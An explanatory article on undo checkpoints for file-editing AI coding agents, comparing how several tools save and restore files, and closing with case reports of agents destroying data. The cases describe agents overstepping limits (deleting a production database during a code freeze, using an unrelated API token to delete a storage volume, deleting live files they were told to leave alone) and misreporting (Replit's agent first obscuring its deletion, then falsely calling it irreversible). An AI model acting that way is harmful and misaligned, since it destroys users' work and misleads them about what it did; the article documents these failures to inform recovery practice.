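# Undo checkpoints and file-editing AI agents: oversight, error recovery and accountability

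## What does an AI agent do to files, and what must undo achieve?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools, such as a file editor or a command line, to carry out a task. Agents now edit program code, spreadsheets and documents directly, whereas earlier chatbots returned text that a person had to copy into place. Because agents make mistakes, many products automatically save a copy of the files, and sometimes of the conversation, that a person can restore later. This copy is usually called a checkpoint, and how much it helps depends partly on how the agent changed the files.

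### One request, from prompt to changed files

In an invented example, a programmer has a project of two hundred files, many of which use a function named `load`. The programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to rename `load` to `load_config` everywhere.

The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, prompts for permission and saves checkpoints. The model itself only produces text. In a glossary, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness passes the request to the model along with standing instructions, and the model replies with a tool call, which specifies one action for the harness to carry out. In this case the call is a search for the word `load`. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.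 The model's next calls are to read the files the search found, then to change them, then to run the project's tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls this a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A single prompt can set off dozens of actions, and the programmer can interrupt at any point.

Each call to the file-editing tool specifies which file to change and what to put in it. Before writing anything, the harness copies the file's current contents for the checkpoint. Depending on the settings, it may also pause and show a permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before the agent carries it out. To judge an edit, the programmer needs a diff, a display of what was added, removed or changed between two versions of a file.

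How much of this the programmer sees beforehand varies. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the programmer must approve every file edit and shell command before it runs. In Auto mode, a second model called an action classifier reviews most actions before they run and blocks those it rates as risky. According to Anthropic, terminal sessions now start in Auto mode, so a programmer who keeps the default settings will see most of the rename only after it has happened.

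If the result looks wrong, the programmer can choose an earlier prompt from a list and restore the files, the conversation or both to that point. The model works from the conversation, so restoring only the files leaves it with a record of edits that no longer exist. If the result looks right, the programmer can commit it to Git, the standard version control program, which keeps a permanent history of the changes the programmer chooses to record. A checkpoint belongs to one working session and the harness eventually deletes it, so Anthropic tells users to continue using Git for anything they want to keep.

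### The same rename through a shell command

The model could also have had the harness run a single shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes as if the programmer had typed it. One short line can quickly replace a word in all two hundred files, but it gives the harness far less information than an editing call does. An editing call names the file in advance, so the harness can copy it before the change. A shell command starts another program, which may rewrite one file or a thousand, empty a folder or contact a server, and the harness has only the text of the command and whatever that program prints. Claude Code's rewind therefore leaves a shell command's changes in place, except, Anthropic notes, in files that Claude had already changed with its editing tools.

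The agent can also do anything else the programmer could do from the command line, including changing files outside the project and using any databases and online services the programmer's account can open. A change to a remote database is an external effect, a consequence outside the saved files, so no file checkpoint covers it. A sandbox limits what a command can affect by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and network, but it does not protect the files inside it.

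The one-line replacement can go wrong because it matches letters rather than function names, so it also changes `load` inside longer names. Suppose the project reads its settings with `json.load`, a function that comes with the programming language. The replacement turns it into `json.load_config`, which does not exist, and the tests fail within seconds. The agent reads the error and fixes it. But the replacement has also turned `payload` into `payload_config` in both the program and its tests, so the tests pass. If `payload` is the name of a field in messages that the program sends to another company's server, the server no longer receives the field it needs, but no error appears on the programmer's machine. This is silent corruption, which means damage to a file's content that raises no error and that nobody has noticed. The checkpoint may be intact, but nobody has a reason to open it.

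### From text editors to agents

Undo is nearly as old as editing text on a screen. In the late 1960s, a group at Brown University built FRESS, a text and hypertext editor that kept each edit in a shadow version of the document so that a user could undo it. *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) gives a fuller account of what undo is for. It describes an assistant program that sat between a programmer and the programming language LISP, keeping a history of commands and the information needed to reverse the effects of each one.

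Teitelman's example resembles the rename. A programmer removes a property from every member of one list, then realises he meant a different list with a similar name. Without undo, he must rebuild the lost information by hand or go back to his last backup and repeat all the useful work he has done since. People who expected trouble could save beforehand, but saving was slow, so they seldom did. Some disasters also came from commands that looked harmless. Automatic saving solved both problems.

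Teitelman's undo was also selective. It could reverse one bad command and leave later ones in place, and he argued that this would remain an advantage even if a computer could save the user's whole environment before every command with no overhead. Today's checkpoints come fairly close to that case, since saving is automatic and adds little overhead. But restoring a checkpoint in Claude Code returns the tracked files to an earlier point in time, which undoes the good edits made since then along with the bad ones.

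He also raised the objection that undo might encourage sloppy habits. He replied that people had said the same of interactive computing in general, and that a programmer who need not foresee every consequence of an experiment has more attention left for the hard parts of the problem. This is reasonable, but he did not test it. The paper reports how often people used the assistant's features over eleven sessions, but does not measure how carefully they worked.

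Bravo, a text editor from the Xerox PARC research centre, had an undo command in 1974, and Apple later asked for one at the top of the Edit menu in every standard Macintosh application. These commands usually reversed something the user had just done in an open document, so the user generally knew what had changed. Someone who has handed a task to an agent may not know what the agent changed.

The step from one document to a whole system came with Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*. They wanted to help the people who run large services, whose errors, by the studies they cite, cause roughly 20% to 50% of outages. Their test case was an e-mail server. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and the server loses mail for several hours. Restoring last night's backup would remove the bad filter, along with all the mail that had arrived since. Brown and Patterson proposed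 three steps instead:

- Rewind: put the whole system, operating system included, back to a saved state from before the damage.
- Repair: let the operator change anything at all in that earlier system, such as the filter's settings.
- Replay: run the users' recorded requests again on the repaired system, so that the lost mail arrives and passes through the correct filter.

Replay works because a separate program logs each request before the mail server handles it. The log records what the user asked for, such as deleting or delivering a message, but not what the faulty server did in response. Copying the later files back instead would have overwritten the repair.

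The prototype was slow, taking almost ten minutes to rewind with 10,000 simulated users. The storage hardware's own restore function took about eight seconds, but that restore could not itself be undone. At peak load, replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so half an hour of traffic took about 23 minutes to replay. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) then evaluated the tool with human participants and reported gains in dependability as well as behaviour that needed improvement. Brown and Patterson left the problem of unsending e-mail to other researchers, and a year earlier, in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, they had remarked that it is hard to distinguish recoverable changes from unrecoverable ones.

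On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced that Claude could create and edit Excel spreadsheets, Word documents, slide decks and PDFs in the company's general-purpose apps. The feature began as a preview and became generally available on paid plans on October 21. Claude creates and edits the files by writing and running programs in a private computer environment. In *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, the software developer Willison (2025) treated the feature as a code interpreter with a confusing name. Editing a spreadsheet this way can resemble running a shell command more than using the editing tool, because a program produces the changed file.

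*Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (Anthropic, September 29, 2025) announced checkpoints for Claude Code. Anthropic recommended them for "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks", reasoning that users could always return to an earlier state of the code. It also said that checkpoints do not cover user edits or shell commands, and advised people to use version control as well.

A checkpoint of this kind supplies the rewind in Brown and Patterson's three steps. It partly helps with the repair, since restoring the conversation puts the original prompt back in the input box, where the user can reword it. It has no replay, so the agent must redo any good work it did after the chosen point, and a language model may not make the same edits twice. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (March 2026) contrasts this variability with the predictability of a fixed script, and quotes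 a PwC consultant who would leave critical changes to scripts. Such a script can also write an "undo file" that holds either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

### When a mistake can be repaired

For a person to repair an agent's mistake, someone must notice it in time, the earlier state must still exist somewhere, and restoring that state must not do more harm than good.

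These conditions are linked, because delay weakens all of them. Say the other company complains about the missing `payload` field after five weeks. Claude Code by default deletes a session's file copies about 30 days after the last one, so the checkpoint has probably gone. Even if a copy survives, restoring it would discard five weeks of other people's changes to the same files to correct one word. A new edit that puts the word back would keep those changes. If the rename has its own commit, Git can also reverse that commit alone, provided later changes do not conflict with it. An hour after the rename, when little else had changed, restoring the checkpoint would have been an easy fix.

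Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents make 100 faulty edits and people notice 60 of them. If 90% of those 60 have a usable earlier state that is worth going back to, people repair 54. Of the 46 faults that remain, 40 went unnoticed, so in this example noticing more faults could help more than improving undo.

| Invented case | Noticed | Restorable, of those noticed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
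| Starting point | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Every noticed edit restorable | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| More edits noticed | 80 | 90% | 72 |

Perfect checkpoints would repair 6 more edits, while raising the number noticed from 60 to 80 would repair 18 more. The second change is twice as large, at twenty percentage points against ten, but noticing more faults also repairs more edits per point. The number repaired is 100 × *n* × *r*, where *n* is the share of faults that people notice and *r* is the share of those that they can restore. From the starting point, one more percentage point of *n* repairs 0.9 of an edit, and one more point of *r* repairs 0.6.

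That ordering holds only if *r* starts out higher than *n*. If an agent did most of its work through shell commands, and people could restore only 30% of the faults they noticed, raising *n* by one point would recover an extra 0.3 of an edit, while raising *r* by one point would recover 0.6, so improving checkpoints would help more. The figure of 18 is also probably too high, because it assumes that the extra 20 faults are as easy to restore as the first 60. Faults that people miss at first tend to surface late, after copies have expired and other work has come to depend on them.

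The same calculation can include Teitelman's worry about sloppy habits. Suppose every edit people notice can now be undone and, knowing this, they check a little less. If they notice 54 edits instead of 60, they repair 54, as many as before.

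## How do checkpoints work, and what do they leave out?

Whether someone can undo an agent's mistake depends mostly on what the harness saved beforehand. Claude Code copies individual files as the agent edits them. Kiro CLI and Cline keep a second, hidden Git history of the project. Aider commits to the project's ordinary Git history, and Replit saves an app's code together with its database.

A harness that tracks editing calls records which files the agent changed through those calls, but not the effects of shell commands. A harness that saves the whole project folder also captures what shell commands change there, but it doesn't distinguish the agent's changes from the programmer's. Tools that can undo more of the agent's changes therefore also tend to overwrite more of the programmer's work.

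### Copying each file before an edit

Claude Code starts a new checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt, but it copies a file only when one of its editing tools (Write, Edit or NotebookEdit) is about to change it. Anthropic describes the same procedure for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, though there the developer must switch checkpointing on.

A restore writes the saved contents back over every file that Claude edited after the chosen prompt and deletes any file that Claude created after it. Files that Claude never edited stay as they are. Each copy is of a whole file, so if the programmer has since fixed a typo by hand in a file that Claude edited, the restore removes that fix too. Amazon's code editor Kiro works in a similar way, and *Never lose your way*, by Vogel and Kiuna, warns Kiro's users about the same loss.

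Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. When it drops an older checkpoint, it deletes the copies that no other checkpoint needs, except the first copy of each file. Its extension for Microsoft's editor VS Code uses that first copy to show what has changed since the session began. The copies remain after the user closes the program, so a session resumed the next day can still be rewound. Claude Code keeps them for about 30 days, after which a restore can fail with the message "No files were restored".

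This method also explains why a restore can undo some shell changes but not others. If Claude edits a settings file with its editing tool and then changes the same file with `sed -i`, a command that rewrites text in place, a restore undoes both changes because it puts back the whole file as it was before the first edit. If Claude runs `sed -i` first, the copy the harness makes before the editing tool's change should already contain the command's change, so restoring that copy would not remove it.

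Anthropic documents other gaps. Claude can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate agent that works on its own and reports back. A restore usually leaves a subagent's edits in place, even though the subagent used the normal editing tools. The exception is a skill, a reusable set of instructions, that runs as a subagent in the foreground during the user's turn. A restore does undo that skill's edits, but such skills run in the background by default, and then a restore does not cover them. This gap is awkward because Anthropic recommends checkpoints for ambitious tasks, which an agent is most likely to split among subagents.

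Claude Code also normally misses changes made outside the session, whether by the programmer or by a second Claude session running at the same time, unless they are in a file that the current session has edited. It also skips linked files, which are paths that lead to a file stored or shared elsewhere. Some package managers create these automatically. A restore now leaves them alone and reports how many it skipped. Before version 2.1.216, an SDK restore wrote and deleted through the links, so it could change files elsewhere.

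### Keeping a hidden Git history

Some agents save their own restore points in a second Git history of the project's files, called a shadow repository. These restore points don't appear in the history that the programmer shares with colleagues.

Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, commits to its shadow repository after every tool call, including shell commands. If it makes three file edits, the user gets three checkpoints. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, the checkpoints include files that the project's own Git does not track, and they last from one editor session to the next. Cline can therefore restore a file that `sed -i` changed or `rm` deleted, as long as the file was in the project. The user can view a diff for any checkpoint before restoring it. Checkpoints take time and disk space, and Cline suggests turning them off if they slow down a very large project.

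Kiro CLI, the command-line version of Kiro, has an experimental checkpoint feature that users have to switch on (*Checkpointing*, last updated in November 2025). It saves a checkpoint for each turn of the conversation and smaller ones for individual tool calls within the turn. By default, a restore brings back changed and deleted files but keeps any files created since the checkpoint. A "hard" restore also deletes tracked files created since then, so that the folder matches the checkpoint. Kiro CLI deletes the shadow repository when the session ends, so users can't use it to undo mistakes they find later.

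Other tools can lose their restore points in the same way, sometimes by accident. In *Rewind doesn't work when opening old chats in CLI*, a user of the coding agent Cursor reported that a June 2026 release of its command-line version lost its rewind history whenever they left and resumed a chat. This is one person's report, and Cursor may have since fixed the bug.

When the user approves a tool that modifies files, Google's Gemini CLI saves a checkpoint before running it. It commits the state of the whole project to a shadow repository in the user's home directory. As Google's *Checkpointing* explains, it also saves the conversation and the pending tool call. Restoring the checkpoint brings back all three, so the user sees the proposed edit again and can run, change or ignore it. The feature is off by default.

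Several other companies have adopted nearly the same design. Salesforce's Agentforce coding agent saves a checkpoint after each tool call. Roo Code warns that restoring a checkpoint overwrites any unsaved work in the editor. IBM warns that accumulated checkpoints can take up a lot of memory and suggests deleting old conversations, which also deletes their checkpoints.

Storage is one reason some developers leave checkpoints off by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that its Hermes Agent no longer saves checkpoints unless the user turns them on, because most users never roll back and the saved copies take up a fair amount of space over time. This default may suit the average user, but someone who needs to roll back once a year will probably discover the setting only then, when there is no checkpoint to restore.

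GitHub's Copilot CLI restores more of the folder than the other tools do. It uses Git to snapshot the workspace at each prompt, and works only in a Git repository with at least one commit. GitHub warns that rewinding reverts everything after the snapshot, including shell changes and the programmer's own edits, and deletes every file created since, whether or not Git tracks it. The user cannot undo the rewind, because Copilot CLI permanently removes the later snapshots. A programmer who wrote a new file while the agent worked would lose it by rewinding to undo the agent's mistake.

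### Using the project's own Git history

Aider, a command-line agent, makes an ordinary Git commit every time it edits a file. If the file already has uncommitted changes from the programmer, Aider commits those first to keep them separate from its own edits. The user can type `/undo` to discard the last change, or use any normal Git command. These commits serve as restore points and last as long as the project's Git history.

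Because Aider commits each edit separately, the programmer can often reverse one edit and keep the later ones. This is closer to the selective undo that Teitelman wanted than a checkpoint restore is. Aider also adds "(aider)" to the author's name on its commits, which helps people trace where a change came from. However, according to Aider's *Git integration*, Aider skips pre-commit hooks by default. These are checks that a project can run before it accepts a commit, so a commit from Aider doesn't show that the change passed them.

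Aider commits automatically after its own edits. If a shell command deletes a file, Git can restore it only if someone had committed it earlier.

### Saving the code and the database together

Replit hosts its users' apps, so it can save things that an agent on a programmer's laptop usually cannot. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the code, other project files, the conversation with the agent and connected databases. Replit Agent creates checkpoints automatically at milestones in its work, and each one is also a Git commit.

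According to Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, when a user previews an old checkpoint, Replit loads the commit along with the information the agent had at the time. It then builds the old code in a temporary environment connected to a branch of the database, which is a separate version of the data from the same moment. The user can try the old app, and if they decide to restore it, the branch replaces the current database.

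Most apps have a development database for building and testing, and a production database that holds real users' data. A checkpoint rollback can restore the development database but not the production one, and Replit's pages are inconsistent about whether it does so by default. According to one page, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it as an extra option. According to a newer page about data recovery, the development database is restored along with the code. It is safest to check the options before confirming a rollback.

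Production data needs a separate procedure called a point-in-time restore, which reaches back 7 days on Replit's Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. A rollback removes all code changes made after the checkpoint, but the user can roll forward again, which Copilot CLI does not allow.

### When the files and the conversation no longer match

Claude Code and Cline let the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Kiro CLI always restores the conversation along with the files to keep them consistent, while the Agent SDK restores only the files. Restoring only one can mislead the model.

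Suppose an agent adds an `apply_discount` function, tests it and reports that it works. The user dislikes the design and restores only the files. The conversation still contains the edit and the successful test, so the agent's next code may call a function that no longer exists. Vaughan (2026) criticizes simple file undo for this problem in an article on AgentRewind, a research system that rolls back the agent's context and environment together.

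If the user restores only the conversation, the function stays in the file but the model has no record of writing it. It may find the function when it next reads the file, or write a second one. Restoring both avoids these mismatches, but the model also loses whatever it learned from the failed attempt and may well try the same thing again unless the user rewords the prompt.

Cline recommends restoring the files alone if the discussion was useful but the code was wrong. This is sensible as long as the user tells the agent that the files have been restored.

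Some users value the conversation restore more than the file restore. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user argues that a false assumption from five messages ago keeps influencing the model even after it is corrected. Git can reverse the resulting edits but cannot remove the assumption from the conversation. The user gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because the harness resends earlier messages to the model with each new one.

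### One session, worked through

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove discount codes from an online shop. In response to this one prompt, the agent does the following:

1. It edits `cart.py` and `prices.py` with its editing tool.
2. It runs `sed -i` to change a line in `shop.ini`.
3. It deletes a folder called `coupons` with `rm -r`.
4. It runs a database migration, a script that changes a database's structure, which removes the `discount` column from the development database.
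5. It commits the new code and pushes it to a remote repository, the shared copy on a server from which the programmer's colleagues work.

The programmer then remembers that one large customer still uses discount codes, and restores everything to the moment before the prompt. In this invented session, checkpoints are on, the database runs on a separate server, and the programmer committed every file before starting. The table shows what should happen according to each company's documentation, not the result of a test.

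| Tool | Two edited files | File changed by `sed -i` | Deleted folder | Development database | Remote repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Kiro CLI | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Aider | Yes | Only with Git commands | Only with Git commands | No | No |
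| Replit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rollback includes it | No |

Kiro CLI restores deleted files, but it also tracks only files modified during the session, and Kiro does not explain how it treats shell commands. Gemini CLI saved the whole project before the first edit, so its snapshot contains `shop.ini` and the `coupons` folder. If the agent had run `rm -r` first, there might have been no snapshot to restore, because Google mentions file-writing tools as the trigger but not shell commands.

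With Claude Code, the programmer can get `shop.ini` and the `coupons` folder back from Git because they had committed both. If the folder had held files nobody had ever committed, those files would be gone.

Cline's documentation claims that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", which is about right for the files in this session. But the restored program queries a `discount` column that the migration removed, so the shop stops working. Before the restore, the new code matched the new database. The programmer could put the column back with a reverse migration, but it would be empty unless someone had a backup of the data.

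No tool in the table undoes the push, so colleagues who update their copies will receive the version without discount codes even if the programmer restores the files locally. Cline also leaves the project's Git history unchanged, so the agent's commit remains and Git will show the restored files as new changes. The programmer can commit and push those changes to correct the shared copy, but this does not remove the version that colleagues have already downloaded.

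Suppose that during the session the programmer also corrected a comment in `cart.py`, after the agent had edited it, and wrote a new file, `notes.md`. Claude Code's restore would remove the correction and keep the notes. Copilot CLI's would remove both, and Kiro CLI's default restore would keep the notes. Claude Code does worst on the shell commands in this session, but it is one of the safer choices for someone who works in the same folder as the agent.

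### Does OpenAI's Codex CLI still have an undo?

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, used to have an undo feature based on what its developers called ghost commits, Git snapshots that Codex took each turn solely as restore points. The OpenAI code change *feat: git tooling for undo* shows that the snapshots left out files that Git ignores unless a developer forced them in. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, an unofficial analysis of the source code, an undo restored tracked files and deleted untracked files created after the snapshot, but kept older untracked files. Repeating the command went back another step.

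OpenAI withdrew the feature in stages. A code change called *chore: un-ship undo* switched it off by default and disabled the `/undo` command. Another, *chore: drop undo from the docs*, removed it from a list of features, where it had been labeled "Experimental". On April 27, 2026, the developers removed the ghost snapshots. According to the entry in the project's change history (jif-oai and pakrym-oai, 2026, *Commit Graph*), undo now only reports that it is unavailable.

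OpenAI's *Config basics* still lists an `undo` setting as stable and off by default, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* has carried the same description. Someone who reads only these pages would conclude that they can turn undo on. In June, Vaughan (2026) gave the command for doing so in *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135*, about five weeks after the code behind the setting was removed.

The accounts conflict because Codex still accepts `undo` in a settings file, so that old files continue to load, even though the feature it switched on no longer exists. The label "stable" is not evidence that the feature still works, because the source code already used that label when OpenAI first switched the feature off. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists `/diff` for reviewing changes, `/fork` for copying a conversation into a new thread and `/resume` for reopening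 a saved one, but neither `/undo` nor `/rewind`.

Codex CLI therefore has no working built-in undo for files, based on OpenAI's code and command list, so it would not restore anything by itself in the discount-code session. The forum user who complained about polluted conversations was still asking OpenAI to reintroduce the command after the release of the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to that user, Codex developer Eric Traut had replied that people commit with Git or ask Codex to undo its own work. Asking the agent can work if the text it replaced is still in the conversation, but the agent cannot restore a folder it deleted without reading.

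### Why a checkpoint is not version control

Anthropic, Kiro's developers and Replit all advise users to keep using Git for long-term history. The reason is how people use checkpoints and ordinary commits, not how the two are stored, since Cline's and Replit's checkpoints are themselves Git commits. A programmer normally decides when to commit, groups related changes, explains them in a message and shares the result with colleagues, who may rely on it for years. A checkpoint is automatic and may capture a half-finished task, so restoring it can leave the user with a program that does not run.

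Codex users have to use Git for both jobs. Vaughan, in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, recommends creating a separate branch before the agent starts, so the user can delete it if the result is bad. Another option is a worktree, a second set of the project's files in a different folder, which lets the user keep working while the agent runs. Neither helps much when the agent's work is mostly good but has a few mistakes. For this, Vaughan describes DiffBack, a community tool that copies the files before the agent runs and afterwards lets the user accept or reject each changed file. In his example, the user keeps 28 of 30 files and restores the other 2.

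Recovery with Git has risks of its own. One of Vaughan's recipes includes `git clean -fd`, which deletes files that Git does not track, including both the agent's unwanted new files and any new file the programmer wrote in the same folder while the agent was running.

An agent can also delete checkpoints and commits stored on the programmer's computer. Gemini CLI's shadow repository is an ordinary folder in the home directory, and a project's own history is usually in a `.git` folder, so a mistaken `rm -r` could delete either one. The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex protects `.git`, among other paths. A copy on another machine is safer still. The push that caused trouble in the discount-code session would have saved the code if the agent had gone on to delete the entire project.

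## What happened when agents destroyed people's files?

Agents have deleted whole projects, in one case including the project's Git history. The losses that drew the most attention between July 2025 and November 2026 involved two company databases, a developer's home directory, 48,218 files from one project and a law professor's lecture notes. A Swedish newspaper blamed an agent for the loss of a television season, which the broadcaster denies. Most owners got their data back, usually from a copy that the agent's command could not reach.

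### Two company databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was on his ninth day of building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing more without permission. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, when the agent saw database queries come back empty, it ran a command that deleted the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. The deleted tables had held live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

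The agent first reported only that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. When he asked whether it had deleted the database, it said it had. He then asked about a rollback, and the agent wrongly replied that the deletion was irreversible. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the loss and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it claimed otherwise. Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation to make its answers more accurate.

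Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that staff had started to separate development and production databases automatically. An agent working on a development copy should then be unable to reach live data. The separation probably also explains why a checkpoint rollback on Replit now doesn't change production data.

The second database belonged to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. It found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where the hosting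 company Railway kept the data.

To do this the agent needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which by Crane's account took nine seconds to remove the production volume and, as far as he could see, all of its backups.

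PocketOS's two safeguards, Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules, were both text for the model to follow. The rule on destructive actions, as the agent quoted it afterwards, forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover a request to a hosting company, although the agent was also under a rule never to guess. Railway had a stronger safeguard for volumes deleted from its dashboard, which could be recovered for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to run whatever they sent it.

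The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

A few days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reported Crane's confirmation that the data had been recovered, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it again. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" even for customers who don't set up their own, and the API request had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Abdelwahab's account suggests, without quite stating it, that the restored data came from the off-site copies. By May 1, deletions through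 the API also had a 48-hour grace period, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

An earlier case makes this recovery look less routine. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer named antjanlaban posted *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's support forum, reporting that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes, also with a `volumeDelete` request. The post mentions no agent. The customer asked whether Railway had any backup from before the deletion, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Perhaps the off-site copies could have saved that data too and nobody checked, or perhaps Railway made an effort for PocketOS that it does not make for every customer. Crane's post had spread widely on X and Hacker News by the time Railway recovered PocketOS's data.

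### Two cleanups that went too far

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script to stop agents leaving junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. The script would give each agent its own folder there and delete that folder when the agent finished. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable proposed extra logic to detect agents that were still running, and Guillemot rejected the result as too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. The harness rated the work as risky and switched to a less capable model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8.

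Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets such as the home directory. The script refused, as it should. But the test then cleaned up after itself, and the cleanup used the same variable name as the test. A simplified version, invented here to show the fault, has three lines:

```
target=$HOME              # a dangerous path to try
check_is_safe "$target"   # the check correctly refuses it
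rm -rf "$target"          # cleanup, meant for a scratch folder
```

By the third line, `target` should have pointed to the test's scratch folder, but it still pointed to the home directory. The cleanup also skipped the check that had just worked. Guillemot interrupted the process too late to save about 700 GB of data, including a week's work. He had no daily backup. He rebuilt most of what he lost from Git, session logs and Nix, a package manager that can reinstall software from saved descriptions.

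Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed, since Fable might have noticed the reused name. This is a guess, because nobody ran the same test with Fable. People also make the same mistake in shell scripts they write by hand.

In the second cleanup, in September, a developer named Craig lost 48,218 files. He had asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software for analyzing historical stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The script that built mirrors could not refresh an existing one, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror first.

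The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location. These led back to the live project. The cleanup script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of those files belonged to the mirror, and the other 48,218 were in the live project.

Two TechRadar reports differ on why the agent destroyed the files. *'I broke something'* attributes the loss to the agent's failure to recognize the junctions as pointers. *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a script that protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. The second account is more specific. If it is correct, the agent tried to guard against the danger but did so incompletely.

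The script also emptied the folders inside `.git` where Git stores file contents and history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. Craig wrote that he had not been using GitHub properly. Neither report mentions any recovery. People who replied to his post suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but he later deleted the post, so it is unclear whether he tried either.

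### A professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from the agent saying that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for fall 2026 and a year of class notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that the agent also listed one wrong page reference in the message, 485 instead of 484, which it had not yet corrected.

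The agent had not restored the files and asked whether Baude could get them back from Dropbox, where he stored them. He recovered them because Dropbox keeps earlier versions on its own servers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published on November 6, 2026, confirms the recovery. Neither outlet explains which command deleted the files or why the page-numbering task involved deleting files.

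### Did an agent delete a television season?

The finished edit of a new season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, disappeared from a server belonging to its production company, Mastiff, about five weeks before the season was due to start on November 22, 2026. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. One source said several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

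The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how the broadcaster, TV4, changed its account within a day. TV4 first blamed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had "acted independently", which did not rule out an agent acting on someone's instructions. She said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

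TV4's newsroom had repeated the claim that AI was responsible before it reported the denial, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* mentions TV4's finding but opens by stating as fact that an agent deleted the edit. TV4 has an interest in a mundane explanation and has kept the details of its investigation private, while Aftonbladet's sources remain anonymous. Without a server log, this case should not count as an agent's mistake. Mastiff has to edit the season again from the raw footage, which survived, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

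### What the cases have in common

| Case | Task | What did the damage | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Build an app | A database command | An instruction to change nothing | Replit restored the data from checkpoints |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | One API request | Written rules for the model | Railway recovered the data within about a week |
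| Guillemot, August 2026 | Write a cleanup script | The cleanup step of a test | A path check that the cleanup bypassed | He rebuilt most of it from Git, Nix and session logs |
| Craig, September 2026 | Repair copies of a project | A cleanup script the agent wrote | An instruction to leave live files alone, and possibly an incomplete guard | No reported recovery |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Unknown | Disputed | A backup that failed | Raw footage survived, the edit did not |
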